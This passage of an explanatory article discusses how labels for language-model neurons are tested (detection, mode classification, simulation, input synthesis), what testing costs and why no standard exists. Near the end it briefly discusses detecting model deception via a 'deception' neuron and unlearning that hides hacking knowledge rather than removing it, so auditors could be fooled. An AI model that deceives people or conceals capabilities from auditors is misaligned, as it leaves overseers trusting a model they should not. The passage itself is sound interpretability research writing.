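In the *detection* test, a judge model predicted from descriptions whether neurons would fire, with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. This isn't very hard for a neuron that fires on something distinctive. The label "song lyrics" would pass easily if the firing passages came from the neuron's strong activations, because random text seldom includes a verse without a chorus, or anything else that would show the label to be too broad.

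The 95% also doesn't carry over to ordinary monitoring. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The judge would flag 95 of the 100, along with 4,995 passages where the neuron is silent, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right. A better detection test would use near misses and report false positives and false negatives separately.

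*Mode classification* tests whether a description helps a judge tell apart a neuron's modes, which Tigges and colleagues found by grouping the circuits around the neuron. A description that is right about the "Colorado" neuron as a whole should help distinguish its Colorado firings from its rare tornado firings. Adding this test is useful because a judge could otherwise do well on a neuron with two functions by knowing only the more common one.

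*Simulation* resembles OpenAI's test, but measures whether the predicted activations are good enough for the model to use. The team predicted a neuron's activation on each token from its description, then used the predictions in place of the real activations. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement would lower it by 0.008, the predictions would lower it by a little under 0.006.

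This is probably the most informative of the four results, because an error counts for more when the model depends on the activation. The label "song lyrics" might well do badly here, since it would predict high activations on verses next to the chorus. However, the 73% figure applies to ranges of high activation, so researchers can infer little from it about weak firings. A description can also do well without being right about the neuron's effect, because the neuron's own output vector turns the predicted activation into that effect.

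In the *input synthesis* test, new text written from a label activated neurons more strongly than anything in the corpus. An entirely wrong label is unlikely to lead to such text. But a broad label can pass if the writer happens to include what the neuron responds to, such as a chorus in a song.

### How much testing is enough?

Having people check one label for every neuron in Qwen3-8B would cost about $320,000 at 72 cents each, and text takes longer to judge than images do. Language models are cheaper raters, but their quality varies. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o's judgements as the reference and found that GPT-4o mini matched them on 79% of texts that clearly expressed the concept, 45% of partial cases and 93% of texts without the concept, though even 93% can be too low for a rare concept. Llama-3.2-1B matched them on only 21% of the clear cases.

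Testing everything is therefore a poor use of money, and the right amount depends on what happens if the label is wrong.

| Use | What to test | If the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing for ideas | A second dataset and some weaker firings | Somebody wastes an afternoon |
| Finding a kind of text | Precision and recall on the text in question, compared with a trained classifier | The filter misses cases or raises false alarms |
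| Steering | The model's output at several strengths, compared with random neurons and a plain prompt | The model does something else |
| A claim about safety | All of the above, near misses, and runs in which the behaviour is known to occur | People trust a model that they shouldn't |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. Under this approach, researchers who want to steer a model would judge a label by whether it leads them to a neuron that steers well. If they want to stop the model from repeating itself, the lyrics neuron's precision on Spanish songs hardly matters.

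Labels need the most testing when they support safety claims, particularly claims that a behaviour is absent because a neuron did not fire. Suppose a "deception" neuron fired in all 30 runs in which a model was known to be deceiving someone. It could still miss almost 10% of such cases, because a neuron with a 10% miss rate would fire in all 30 runs about 4% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a miss, and the result would cover only the kinds of deception that the researchers had thought to include.

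The model may also still be capable of the missing behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who saw that the neurons labelled "hacking" had stopped activating in such a model could easily conclude, wrongly, that the knowledge was gone.

### No agreed standard

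Puri and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that there were no widely accepted measures of the quality of free-text descriptions, and that different groups used their own. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey published later that year (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. Its table lists ten studies that used OpenAI's simulation correlation and only three that tested descriptions by steering or other interventions. Feldhus and Kopf also saw a growing demand for stricter causal tests.

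*SAEBench* (2025) is the nearest thing to a common standard for sparse autoencoders. It combines several kinds of test, but it scores the labels themselves with the kind of judge test that broad labels often pass. In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* introduced another framework, aimed at hidden polysemanticity and redundancy.

Some researchers have begun to reuse one another's tests. *Semantic Regexes* scored its labels on all four of FADE's measures and on an older detection test. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one set of features for several language models, keeps a label only if its clarity is at least 0.9, and then tests the same label on the other models. Testing on another model is demanding, and few others have tried it. The clarity threshold is easier to meet. Text written from the label must activate the feature more strongly than random text does in 95% of comparisons,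 and the label "song lyrics" would probably have passed.
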